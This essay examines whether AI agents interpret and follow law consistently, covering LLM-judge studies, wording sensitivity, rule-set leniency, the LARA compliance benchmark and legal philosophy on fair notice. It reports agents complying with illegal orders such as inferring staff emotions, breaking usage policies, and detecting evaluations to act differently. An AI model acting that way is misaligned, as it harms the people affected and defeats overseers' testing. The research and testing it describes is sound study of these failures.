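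*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared AI and human marking of essays from the Thai bar exam. Three leading models scored 0.77 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, while the human examiners scored 0.36. On points the marking rules did not cover, the examiners had split between a majority and a minority reading. None of the 26 models in the wider test reproduced the minority reading, whatever their size, price or maker.

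Models don't always agree, though. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked models whether a party should break a contract when it has a more profitable offer and can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 advised breach every time, Gemini Pro in 71.3 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9 percent. This is advice on what to do more than interpretation of the law, but an agent has to make such decisions too.

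The best models since late 2025 give nearly the same answer every time to a routine legal question when they have all the sources. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for these models on questions as hard as an appeal that divides the judges.

### Nine ways to ask about insurance

*Prompting from the bench* tested whether a model's answer depends on how a question is worded, which repeating the question word for word can't reveal. It used 138 short disputes based on real insurance contracts. In one, a driver's policy covers "car accessories" and a minor accident damages his GPS unit. The model has to say whether the policy covers the unit, based on how ordinary English speakers would understand "accessory". More than 1,300 Americans had answered the same questions in an earlier survey, about 30 for each dispute.

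Each of 15 models judged each dispute in nine question formats. Some formats changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, some added a "not", and two offered lettered options. The researchers converted every reply into "covered" or "not covered", so a consistent model should have given the same verdict nine times. All nine verdicts matched in 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. For Llama-70B, a large model, changing the statement from "John is covered" to "John is not covered" moved the share of "covered" verdicts by more than 40 percentage points.

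GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was more consistent than the figure of 9 in 2,070 suggests. It gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 disputes. Four formats produced two thirds of all the minority verdicts, and three of those four used questions about disagreement or added a "not". A question like "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" would confuse many people too. Still, even without those four formats, wording mattered, as the remaining five produced a unanimous verdict only a third of the time.

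The choice of models limits how much the test shows about agents in 2026. Some American judges have suggested that a language model can show what words ordinarily mean because it was trained on so much ordinary English. To test that argument, the researchers chose mostly small open models with little further training. Three of them gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so their answers probably did not depend on the facts at all. The researchers also took each verdict from the first word of the reply, which left the models no room to reason. A current agent usually reasons before answering, and should not be expected to do as badly.

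The comparison with human answers has a similar limit, but it also measures how closely models agree with people, which a consistency score cannot. GPT-4's answers came closest to those of the survey respondents. On the plain question, how strongly it leaned towards "covered" explained 60 percent of the variation in how many people gave that answer. With the best possible cut-off, it predicted the majority's answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered".

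One of GPT-4's misses concerned a sculptor, Belinda, who fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint ruins the floor and walls. Her policy covers "escape of water" from an "internal source". GPT-4 leaned heavily towards saying she was covered, but only 17 percent of people agreed. The question was about the words "internal source", but those who disagreed may have been thinking that paint isn't water.

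An agent usually works from the same written instructions for every file. If the housing agency's agent is sensitive to wording, the way a staff member phrased one sentence could therefore tilt every close case in the city in the same direction, rather than causing random errors among tenants.

### One rule among fifty-seven

An agent that follows a legal code reads many provisions together, which can change how it interprets each one. Liao and colleagues measured this effect in six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, using 57 rules and 500 scenarios, mostly exchanges between a person and an AI system. The rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's published specification for its own models, and some of them, such as "Be warm" and "Be curious", are very unlike statutes.

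In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old who has trouble sleeping. The AI system replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given the full set of rules, which includes the same one.

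The measure of inconsistency rests on a simple assumption, that conduct which breaks one rule breaks the set. Liao and colleagues score a verdict of "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. For a scenario *s* and a set of rules *C*, the model is consistent if its verdict on the whole set equals the highest of its verdicts on the separate rules:

$$Y_C(s) = \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

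The inconsistency rate is the share of scenarios in which the two sides differ. In all six models, it rose as the set of rules grew, from roughly 10–30 percent with two rules to 40–80 percent with all 57. In almost every mismatch, the model excused conduct under the full set that it had condemned under a single rule.

Part of this growth comes simply from checking more rules. Suppose a model wrongly reports a violation in one of every hundred single-rule checks. With two rules, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 2 percent of scenarios. With 57 rules, that rises to about 44 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 0.44). Even a judge that read the whole set flawlessly would then look inconsistent and lenient compared with those checks. So the rise from 10 or 30 percent to 40 or 80 percent doesn't by itself show that a longer text makes a model more error-prone.

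Liao and colleagues also had the models give a verdict on each of the 57 rules while looking at the full set. Depending on the model, 65 to 79 percent of the rules got significantly different verdicts from those they got alone, and nearly all the shifts were toward leniency. An accumulation of false alarms could not explain these shifts in the verdicts on individual rules. The models' overall verdicts almost perfectly matched the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same response, so the change came when the models judged each rule alongside the others, before they combined the results.

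Many of the largest shifts affected rules of style, where leniency does little harm. But all six models also became less likely to find a breach of a safety rule that forbids an AI system from pursuing goals nobody gave it. Leniency also increased for other rules that OpenAI ranks at the top of its specification, including one about preventing imminent harm. Liao and colleagues had removed the ranking from their simplified version of the specification, but they report that the main findings held when they restored it.

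It is harder to tell whether the lenient verdicts are mistakes. Courts also read a provision in light of the surrounding text, and an exception in one section can properly excuse what another section forbids. But a rule that an assistant should be curious creates no exception to a rule about medical advice. The specification has no official set of correct answers, so the experiment shows that the two ways of asking conflict, but not which one is right. In some scenarios, the single-rule check may have been too strict.

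Statutes differ from this rule set in ways that could strengthen or weaken the result. They define their terms, refer to one another, and often state which provision prevails, which might help a model. But they are also far longer, and nobody has extended the measurements from 57 rules to the thousands in a legal code. If the leniency carries over, it would matter most for rules that protect people from the agent's principal. An agent given the whole housing code might be less likely to notice that the director's order to count every deposit violates one of its sections.

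### Three attempts at repair

Liao and colleagues first tried changing the instructions to require a verdict on every rule. Without this requirement, some models worked through most of the rules, some looked only at those that seemed suspect, and one appeared to pick rules at random. The requirement made Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent, but it made Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5 less consistent. These results suggest that a housing agency should test a checklist on its own model before adding it as a safeguard.

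Training worked better. The researchers recorded Gemma-4-31B's verdicts on each rule alone. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, and scored its verdicts on the full set of rules by how well they agreed with the recorded ones. On scenarios held back from training, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. The trained model changed 36.4 percent of its full-set verdicts but only 3.7 percent of its single-rule verdicts, so it became more consistent mainly by changing how it judged the rules as a set. Its reasoning also grew longer, from an average of about 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

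That result shows that designers can make the two kinds of verdict agree, but they chose the direction of the change. As Liao and colleagues say, they could equally have trained the single-rule verdicts to match the lenient ones. The score would have improved either way. For a legal agent, somebody would have to decide which of the two readings should prevail, and the inconsistency rate would not help them decide.

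The third repair rewrote the rules and left the model unchanged. A program called RuleForge, which builds on He and colleagues' work on ambiguous rules, sets two AI systems against each other. One searches for scenarios on which a panel of judges splits, and the other amends the rules to remove the split while trying to keep their original purpose. The researchers ran the program ten times and tested the two rule sets with the best training scores. Under these rule sets, judgments went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8 and 21.4 percent of new scenarios, and from consistent to inconsistent on about 4 percent.

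Both rewritten sets had gained rules that set out priorities and exemptions for other rules. Drafters of statutes use the same device, so this may be the most encouraging of the three results for law. But OpenAI can amend its own specification at will, whereas a company that builds a housing agent cannot amend the housing code. Liao and colleagues also say that people should check every set the program produces, since a clearer rule may no longer be the one its makers wanted.

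### Agents under European law

Interpreting the law consistently doesn't protect people if the agent ignores that interpretation. In May 2026 Aithos, a foundation that studies decision-making by AI systems, published the Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents (LARA), a test of how agents behave. It puts an agent in a simulated job with email, customer records and a calendar, and gives it a task that it can complete only by breaking European law. The ten scenarios draw on the General Data Protection Regulation, which governs personal data, and the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI.

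In one scenario, routine low-battery messages worry an elderly customer, and the agent has orders to sell upgrades to everyone. In another, a team leader asks for a report on staff engagement based on their messages, but the AI Act forbids inferring employees' emotions this way. A second AI system plays the other people involved and supplies the results of the agent's actions. It also reads the agent's private reasoning and uses it to press harder, so LARA measures how well agents resist pressure, not how often they break the law in ordinary work.

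In the first round, which covered 12 models and more than 3,000 runs, the models obeyed the law in 7 to 54 percent of runs on average. Every model failed the report on staff emotions every time. A compliance rate is a poor guide to stability because a model that scores 50 percent may obey the law in half of the runs of every scenario, or it may always obey in five scenarios and never in the other five.

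The early tests didn't tell the agents to obey European law, or even that it applied. In the follow-up, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the instructions named the jurisdiction, told the agent to follow the law, supplied the text of the relevant provisions, and gave worked examples of the breaches that the scenarios invite. Average compliance rose from 31 to 44 percent. The best model reached about 70 percent, and no open-weight model got above 39 percent.

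Supplying the law prevented some of the original violations, so those must have come from not knowing or not considering it. The remaining violations are harder to explain as misreading, because the agent was given both the statute and an example of the forbidden act and would have had to misapply both. Models can also apparently recognise violations that they would themselves commit. The panel that scores the runs consists of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and models from all three families broke the law when they acted as agents. Yet when the panel read the transcripts and was asked directly whether a provision had been broken, its verdicts agreed with human reviewers in 96.7 percent of cases.

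In some transcripts, the model appears to simply disregard the law. When asked to infer employees' emotions, Claude Opus 4.7 warned the user about the request but then complied, citing the manager's authority and an instruction not to override explicit orders. In a scenario about hidden data-sharing partners, the same model questioned its orders in every run but did not always act on its doubts, usually refusing but complying 8 percent of the time. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice.

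"Disregard" may be too strong a word. A reader of the follow-up objected that the agent's deployer had told it both to do something illegal and not to break the law. An agent that obeys the more specific order may have misjudged which instruction takes priority rather than disregarded the law. Another reader replied that companies do issue such conflicting orders, for instance when the legal department writes one part of the instructions and the marketing department another. A law-following agent is meant to put the law first in exactly these conflicts. LARA shows that the models on sale in mid-2026 did not reliably do this, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model trained to do so would behave.

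The follow-up also measured how often models broke their own makers' usage policies. The rate ranged from 2 percent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 percent for Grok 4.3. Two makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also publish commitments about how the model itself will behave, and their models broke the policies least often. Training an agent towards a written standard may therefore get it to follow that standard, though the policies differ in strictness and nobody corrected the AI judges' verdicts in this part of the study.

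Relying on AI judges requires care because they also interpret rules. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 judge models on general tasks and found that their repeat reliability averaged 0.943 out of 1 on an easier set of questions and 0.911 on a harder one. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had judge models score records of agents' conduct under a written policy, then reworded the policy in ways intended to preserve its meaning. Depending on the model, up to 43 percent of the changed verdicts came in clear cases where the judge had no good reason to change. In one record, the agent had refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe in every run under the original policy, but safe after the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front.

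LARA has some protection against this. It uses three judges, which reduces the effect of one judge's error, and lawyers and other reviewers corrected the panel's verdicts on the legal scenarios in the first round. The reviewers may have seen each AI verdict before forming their own view, which would inflate the agreement rate. But a compliance rate of 44 percent would still be low after correcting for a scoring error of a few percent. Such an error matters more when a model obeys the law in nearly every run, because many of the remaining "violations" could then be the judges' mistakes.

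### From a test question to a caseload

Nobody appears to have run the experiment that an agency most needs, in which an agent handles the same realistic file many times and states its reading of the law each time before it acts. The tests built on legal questions and rule sets record only answers, while LARA records what the agent does but not a separate verdict from it. An agency that recorded both could tell a tenant whether her rent changed because the agent interpreted "regular" differently or because it didn't follow its own interpretation.

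Most of the tests also give the model the relevant law and facts, whereas an agent often has to find them. The experiment in National Law Review included research tasks that required a model to identify and cite the relevant authorities, and all four models scored below 26 percent for consistency on the complex ones. Current models may do much better, but an agent that retrieves last year's housing regulation in one run and this year's in the next will give unstable answers even if it interprets each text the same way every time.

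A file also contains more than one question. Suppose the agent must decide ten things about the tenant, including which deposits are gifts and how much notice she gets, and two runs agree on each one 98 percent of the time. If the ten decisions are independent, the runs will agree on all of them only 82 percent of the time. Many of the differences would not affect the rent, but a missed hearing or a short notice period can matter as much to her as the rent does.

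The number of tenants affected depends on the share of real files that are hard, which none of the studies reports. In a city with 20,000 subsidised households, if one file in twenty is as difficult as a split appeal and a second run would change the answer in a fifth of those, chance would decide the outcome for 200 households a year. If the agent is as consistent as GPT-5 was on the car accident, the number may be close to zero. But if it consistently misreads a rule, as GPT-4.1 did in Wyoming, the mistake would affect every household to which that rule applies.

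## Predictability and fair notice

A tenant whose rent depends on which run the agency happened to keep has a complaint even if either rent would be lawful. She could have studied the regulation all year without learning what she would owe. One can build her complaint into an argument that instability defeats the whole idea of a law-following agent:

1. Law guides conduct by letting people foresee how officials and courts will apply it.
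2. In practice, what limits a law-following agent is its own reading of the law, whatever the text really means.
3. If that reading varies with things that have no legal relevance, nobody can foresee it from the text.
4. So the text does not constrain the agent.

Supporters of law-following agents share some of this worry. Kolt, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that random variation in models' output could make high-stakes decisions more arbitrary and so threaten the rule of law.

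The argument has a gap, however, because its premises are about what people can foresee and its conclusion is about what constrains the agent. It needs the further premise that a text constrains an agent only as far as someone who knows the text and the facts can foresee what the agent will do. That is often true. If the regulation controls the decision about the sister's money, anyone who knows the regulation and the payments should be able to work out the decision. But a text can constrain an agent even when people can't foresee its decision, and the argument is weaker in those cases.

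The claim about the agent's own reading is the least controversial, because nobody reviews that reading before the rent notice goes out. He and colleagues suggest that consistent interpretation is hard for people and may be even harder for AI agents.

### Why law has to be foreseeable

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued for foreseeable law in *The Morality of Law* (1964), using a story about an inept king called Rex. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists the eight ways Rex goes wrong. He can decide every case ad hoc, keep his rules from the people they bind, legislate retroactively, or administer different rules from the ones he announced. His rules can also be incomprehensible, contradict one another, require the impossible, or change too often for anyone to act on them.

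In the last case, Rex fails because official action is not congruent with the declared rule, and an unstable agent fails in the same way. Whenever a run leaves out a father's monthly $200, the agency has administered a rule that the city never announced. Using an agent can also lead to problems similar to some of Rex's other failures. A supplier that replaces the model every few months may in effect change the rule each time, although the regulation stays the same. And if close cases depend on how the agent's instructions are phrased, they are decided partly by text that no tenant has seen.

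Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022) explains that, for Fuller, each of the eight failures points to a feature that law must have, so a ruler whose rules completely lacked any one of these features would have made no law at all. Hart reviewed Fuller's book and doubted that the list had much to do with morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, he thought it read more like advice on how to legislate effectively. The argument about agents doesn't depend on who was right, because law that people cannot foresee guides them poorly even if it does them no moral wrong.

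Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, set a less demanding standard. *A Conversation on the Rule of Law* (2025) quotes his view that law "must be capable of guiding behaviour, however inefficiently". Raz connected this with dignity, since respecting people includes treating them as able to plan their futures. To plan hers, the tenant needs to know whether to set aside 30 cents of every dollar her sister sends.

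John Locke's version of the worry fits a diligent agent better than the story of Rex does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke thought people wanted government partly to escape one another's unpredictable opinions, which were a problem even when everyone reasoned as carefully as they could. An agent may write a careful page about the word "regular" for every file and still leave tenants unable to predict its decisions.

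American courts enforce part of this ideal through the void-for-vagueness doctrine, striking down laws that do not define clearly enough what they forbid. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court described three harms of vague laws. They trap innocent people who had no fair warning. They leave police, judges and juries to settle policy case by case, which invites arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement. And when they touch on free speech, people avoid anything the law might cover, including things they have a right to do.

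The justices upheld the law in that case because of how a state court had interpreted similar wording. In April 1969 about 200 people demonstrated beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over black students' grievances. One of them, Richard Grayned, was convicted under an ordinance against any noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The justices admitted that "tends to disturb" might have troubled them if they had only the text to consider. But Illinois's highest court had already interpreted similar wording in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat of violence, so they expected it to limit the Rockford ordinance to actual or imminent disruption. They added that how enforcement officials interpret a law may also count to some degree.

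Fair notice can therefore come partly from a settled way of reading a rule's words. An agent that interprets a loosely worded rule differently from one file to the next removes this source of notice, which helped to save the Rockford ordinance. Four months before the Rockford decision, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance in *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) because it gave people no fair notice and encouraged "arbitrary and erratic arrests".

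Judges have treated their own inconsistent rulings as evidence that a law is vague. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a clause that increased prison sentences for people whose earlier crimes posed enough risk to others. A trial court had used it to give 15 years in prison to a man who had once unlawfully possessed a short-barrelled shotgun. The majority struck the clause down, writing that the court's "repeated attempts and repeated failures" to find a principled standard confirmed that the clause was hopelessly indeterminate (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Johnson v. United States*). In the legal commentator Rory Little's summary of the majority's view, the court's record with the clause was by then so uneven that only "guesswork and intuition" remained.

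None of this gives the tenant grounds to sue. The doctrine applies to laws, chiefly criminal ones, and a clear regulation does not become vague because an AI misreads it. But the cases support the premise about foresight, since the judges treated fair warning of how a law applies as something government owes people.

### Who has to foresee what

Nobody can foresee an unstable reading from the text alone, but some people can foresee it in other ways. The agent's principal needs to know which orders the agent will refuse. The housing director can find out by first trying an order on a copy of the agent, with the same wording and documents. If wording causes most of the variation, she will learn a good deal from the trial.

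The tenant has only the regulation and her bank statements. At best, she could guess the answer the agent gives most often, and her chance of being right would then equal the agent's stability score on her file. If that score is 60 percent, she can't predict the result more than six times in ten, however well she knows the law. She may well do worse, because she can't learn from the regulation which answer is most common. If she relies on the correct reading and the agent reaches it in only 40 percent of runs, her prediction will usually be wrong.

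The same agent can therefore be fairly predictable to the people who run it but unpredictable to the people it affects. This problem also arises outside housing. A photographer deciding whether to post her pictures online needs to know whether other people's agents will respect her licence, but she has no copy of those agents to test it on.

A regulator needs to know how often agents misread the law, who bears the mistakes, and whether the figures will still hold next month, but she rarely needs to foresee any single decision. The city council, by contrast, writes rules to change what happens, so if it replaces "regular" with "in at least nine months out of twelve", it must be able to expect the agent's decisions to change to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes law as setting requirements for citizens and giving instructions to officials. When an agent does an official's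 job and its reading of a rule shifts, the agency applies a different rule from the one tenants live by.

Strangers also rely on predictable law when they deal with one another. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that developers should hold AI systems to a fixed minimum that includes lawfulness, and it describes the rule of law as predictable, uniformly applied rules that make large-scale cooperation possible. It focuses mainly on AI systems that help people with wrongdoing such as bribery and fraud. But an agent that refuses every bribe could still damage that predictability by applying ordinary rules unevenly.

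### Three imaginary readers

Suppose the agent always takes "regular" to mean "in every month of the year". The sister's seven payments never count, and a father's monthly payments stop counting if he misses one. Most lawyers would call this reading too narrow, but tenants who knew about it could plan around it. The English judge Lord Mansfield held in 1774 that in commercial dealings it matters more that a rule is certain than which rule it is. Merchants can adjust their prices to almost any rule. But a rent rule determines who pays, so if the council meant to count most family support, this reading loses it money every year, even if everyone can predict the loss.

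Tenants who relied on the agent's habit might have a claim of their own. DBx (2021) quotes Fuller's view that government should respect the justified expectations it creates in situations that no announced rule controls. The rent regulation is an announced rule, so tenants could perhaps ask for no more than a warning before the agency corrects the agent. To rely on the habit, they would also have to know about it, and they do not see each other's files. However stable the agent's conduct is, it still departs from the text.

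Suppose an agent always reaches the legally correct answer, but by reasoning that no human can follow. A tenant with an easy case would lose little, because she could work out the correct answer herself and the agent would agree. In a hard case she couldn't foresee the answer, and learning afterwards that it was correct would not help her plan. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a related possibility, in which AI systems that outperform humans write judicial opinions in reasoning that people cannot decipher. People might then struggle to find clear standards in the opinions, and the law would become less intelligible.

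Yet the text fully constrains this agent, because we have supposed that the agent always gets the law right. A text can therefore constrain an agent even when people cannot foresee its decisions, so the premise needed to complete the argument is not true in general. A weaker claim is still true, which is that if people cannot foresee an agent's decisions from the text, they have little way of knowing whether the text constrains it.

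Kolt raises a different concern about the stability of law, which is that AI systems may produce new rules faster than people can learn them. An unstable interpreter puts the tenant in much the same position even when no one has made a new rule. Kolt also acknowledges that AI systems might strengthen the rule of law by making law more consistent.

The remaining case is an agent that is steady when the facts are clear and wavers only near the borderline. Let *m* be the number of months in which the tenant receives money, and suppose that the agent's chance of counting it is

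$$p(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(m-6.5)}}$$

The constant *k* sets how sharply the answer changes around the half-year mark. If *k* is 2, the agent counts money that arrives in seven months of the year 73 percent of the time, in eight months 95 percent, and in nine months more than 99 percent. A tenant can plan around this. For example, her sister could send the same total in four larger payments, and the agent would almost certainly leave it out.

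If *k* is 0.5, the outcome is uncertain across the whole range. The agent counts money that arrives in seven months of the year 56 percent of the time, and it still leaves out money that arrives in all twelve 6 percent of the time, so no arrangement with the sister is safe. The argument from foresight has little force against the first agent and much more against this one, although both are inconsistent.

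Even the first agent is tolerable only if people can tell which cases are borderline for it. In the experiments on split appeals, most instability was specific to each model, so an agent may give inconsistent answers in cases that a lawyer would consider clear.

### Degrees, standards and error rates

A defender of law-following agents could reply that constraint is a matter of degree. Raz's phrase "however inefficiently" allows for this, and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in the Rockford case that nobody can expect "mathematical certainty" from language. The reply is correct, so the argument should instead conclude that a legal text constrains an agent less the more the agent's reading depends on anything besides the law and the facts. Measured instability has ranged from none on a routine lawsuit to about half the cases in a set of very hard appeals, so the loss of constraint may be trivial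 or severe.

But a high average does not help an individual predict her own case. Even if the agent follows the regulation in 98 percent of cases, a tenant cannot tell from the regulation whether she will get the correct rent or the wrong one.

Another reply is that some laws are unpredictable by design. A legislature may require drivers to keep to a "reasonable" speed because it cannot list every combination of fog, traffic and road surface. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such standards show some respect for people's own judgment. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought one could write a history of the rule of law's decline around their spread, but legal systems everywhere use them. "Regular income" is also a standard, so the tenant could never have been certain whether seven payments met it.

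A standard lets the answer vary with the circumstances, though. Fog is a good reason to call 50 miles an hour unreasonable, but the order of the documents in a file is irrelevant. When an agent's answer depends on that order, people face more uncertainty without the flexibility the legislature wanted when it chose a standard over a fixed number. The reply still has some force, because an unstable agent reduces predictability less where a standard already leaves people guessing than it would under a speed limit.

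Regulators may say that they can manage with a known error rate, as they do with medicines and machinery. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions a year and misreads the law in 2 percent of them. The expected number of errors is 20,000, and if the errors are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 140$$

A regulator could then predict the year's total to within about 300. She could budget for corrections, set up a compensation fund and demand a lower rate next year. Knowing the error rate makes an agent easier to govern, but it does not give the 20,000 people fair notice, because none of them could have known beforehand that the agent would misapply the law to them.

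Whether 20,000 errors are too many depends on the stakes and the alternatives, since human officials also make mistakes. A tenant who pays $29 a month too much may get it back on appeal, but a person wrongly reported to the police by an agent may lose a job before anybody reviews the case. The forecast could also fail because it assumes that errors are independent. If a supplier's update changes how the agent interprets one common word, thousands of extra errors could occur at once, all in the same direction.

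### Testing before deployment

O'Keefe and colleagues want pre-deployment tests to decide whether anyone may use an agent in a high-stakes setting. Kolt and colleagues suggest that independent testers could check an agent's compliance before and after release, and that a government body could certify it for high-risk work. They also suggest that developers could have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets an adequate standard. All of these checks rely on using an agent's past behavior to predict what it will do.

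With a perfectly stable agent, one trial settles how it will treat that file, at least until somebody changes the law or the facts. One trial of an unstable agent shows only one of the answers it can give, so the tester has to estimate a rate. Suppose she runs 300 independent trials and finds no failures. The calculation that set a limit on GPT-5's error rate then gives a limit on the agent's failure rate, *p*:

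$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

After about 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails no more than about 1 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials. A 1 percent failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million decisions, and lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failure-free trials.

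The limit also holds only for the kinds of prompt in the test. Suppose that none of the 300 test files contained a message from the director, but that one real file in ten comes with a memo demanding a particular result. The test allows for a 1 percent failure rate on ordinary files and gives no information about files with memos. If the agent failed on every one of those, its overall failure rate could be as high as

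$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.109$$

or almost 11 percent. So bad a result may be unlikely, but 300 clean trials on ordinary files cannot rule it out.

Repeating the same files with different wording helps less than running the same number of trials on different files. If the tester uses 30 files in ten phrasings each, and all ten phrasings of a file pass or fail together, she has in effect run 30 trials, and the limit is nearly 10 percent.

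An unstable interpreter takes more trials to test than a stable one, because the tester has to vary not only the law and the facts but also anything else that might change the reading. With five phrasings, four document orders and three versions of the model, each file needs 60 trials, so 300 trials would cover only five files. When the supplier releases a fourth version, the existing results are not direct evidence about it.

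Kolt and colleagues recognise that random variation makes evaluation harder, and suggest testing agents at different temperatures and with access to different tools. They also recommend red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a system fail. This can uncover failures that a random sample would miss, such as an agent giving way to one kind of memo. It does not produce a failure rate, because nobody knows how often those inputs will occur in real use.

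Kolt points out that AI agents often detect that they are being evaluated and then act differently, which makes the results less informative. This difference between tests and real use is especially hard to remove. Whether a file is part of a test has no bearing on what "regular" means, so an agent that reads the word differently when it detects a test is an unstable interpreter. Repeated trials will not reveal this instability if they all look like tests.

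Checks on real decisions after deployment largely avoid that problem, and the arithmetic is the same. If the agent fails in 1 percent of real cases, an auditor who examines 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. But by then the tenants in those files have already received their rent notices. The auditor also has to run each file again with different wording, because the agent may have reached a correct decision by luck.

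## Treating like cases alike

Suppose the tenant has a neighbour whose sister also sent her $1,150 in seven of the last twelve months. The two households are the same in every respect the regulation mentions, and both women claim that the money is not regular income. The agent accepts the neighbour's claim and rejects the tenant's, so the tenant pays $345 a year more. Even if she never expected to be able to predict the decision, she can object that the agency has treated her worse than someone in the same position.

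If the agent accepts a fraction *q* of identical claims, and its runs are independent, the chance that two such tenants get different answers is

$$2q(1-q)$$

The factor of 2 is there because either tenant could be the one who loses. An agent that accepts 70 percent of these claims has a stability score of 70 percent and gives the two tenants different answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With ten such tenants, the chance that all get the same answer is about 3 percent. An agent that accepts 99 percent of identical claims would give two tenants different answers only 2 percent of the time, but it would give 200 tenants the same answer only 13 percent of the time.

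### What makes two cases alike

Formal justice is the principle that cases alike in every legally relevant respect should get the same result. Hart explains it in the *Justice and Morality* chapter of *The Concept of Law* through the precept "treat like cases alike", adding that different cases should be treated differently. The precept never varies, but it gives no guidance until somebody settles which similarities count, because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. For example, a law against murder should ignore a murderer's hair color, but it would be unjust if it treated the sane and the insane alike.

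People with different moral outlooks may never agree on which likenesses a law ought to recognise. Hart thought the question was much easier when the complaint is about how officials apply a law, because the law itself determines which likenesses are relevant. The rent regulation mentions the source and regularity of a payment, but not surnames or the order of papers in a file. For Hart, applying a law justly means applying the same general rule to everyone "without prejudice, interest, or caprice". A random draw is a very clear case of caprice, even though it involves no prejudice or interest.

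Treating like cases alike is a modest demand. Hart accepted that officials could justly administer an unjust law, such as one that kept people out of parks because of their colour, if they punished only those who had broken it and gave them a fair trial. An agent that applied a cruel rent rule identically to every household would also meet the demand.

### Whether the principle adds anything

The law professor Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike is superfluous. He reasoned that values outside the principle must determine who is alike and what they are owed, and that once officials know those values, they can give each person what she is owed without appealing to equality. Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* summarises the argument as the claim that statements about equality reduce to simpler statements about rights, and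 that reasoning through equality causes confusion.

Westen is persuasive about clear cases. Suppose two tenants each get $200 from their fathers every month, and the agent counts the first father's money but not the second's. The regulation covers both payments, so ignoring the second is wrong regardless of how the agent treated the first. Comparing the tenants adds nothing to that complaint and could mislead, since the agency could also make them equal by ignoring both payments. In *The Substance of Equality*, Waldron (1991) repeats an example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself, which is unjust to them even though he treats nobody unequally.

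Waldron nevertheless thinks Westen goes too far, because people often have to appeal to the equal worth of human beings when they argue about which principles should govern. *In Defense of Equality* (Chemerinsky 1983) replies that Westen has proved only that equality is insufficient by itself, and that no other concept explains why different treatment matters at all. Peters (1997) agrees with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology but thinks a non-tautological version is possible.

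The sisters' payments test these replies better than the fathers' payments do. If the word "regular" supports either answer, neither tenant has a legal right to a particular rent, and each decision is lawful on its own. The fault appears only when somebody compares them. Westen could answer that each tenant has a right to have one general rule applied, and that an agency has not done this if it counts seven payments for one household and ignores seven for another. That seems correct, but a right to be judged by the same rule as one's neighbour is very close to formal justice. Chemerinsky similarly complains that Westen keeps equality and merely relabels it.

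Waldron uses a related idea, universalizability. A judgment is universalizable only if the person making it would judge every relevantly similar case the same way, and did not choose the criteria for similarity to get the result he wants. If the only redhead at a party says that redheads should always get extra cake, he fails the second condition. The agent may write in one tenant's file that seven payments in a year amount to a habit, and in another's that seven payments are too irregular to count. Each explanation applies equally to the other tenant, so neither explains why their rents differ.

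### Chance and bias

*LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of language models as judges, treats different sentences for similar offenders as a sign of unwarranted inequality, even if the inconsistency involves no bias. The housing agency's inconsistency could come from chance or from bias, and the 42 percent figure doesn't distinguish between them. An agent that accepts 70 percent of identical claims at random would treat two randomly chosen tenants differently 42 percent of the time. So would an agent that rejects every claim from tenants with foreign surnames, if they make up 30 percent of the total, and accepts all the others.

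If nothing in the files changes for a decade, the random agent charges each tenant the extra $345 in about three of the ten years, or about $1,035 in all. Only about one tenant in a hundred pays it in seven or more of those years. The other agent charges each tenant with a foreign surname $3,450 over the decade and charges nobody else. The city collects the same amount from both agents' decisions, but the second agent puts the whole burden on the same people, who may well face similar treatment from landlords and employers. That is a good reason to regard stable bias as the more serious wrong.

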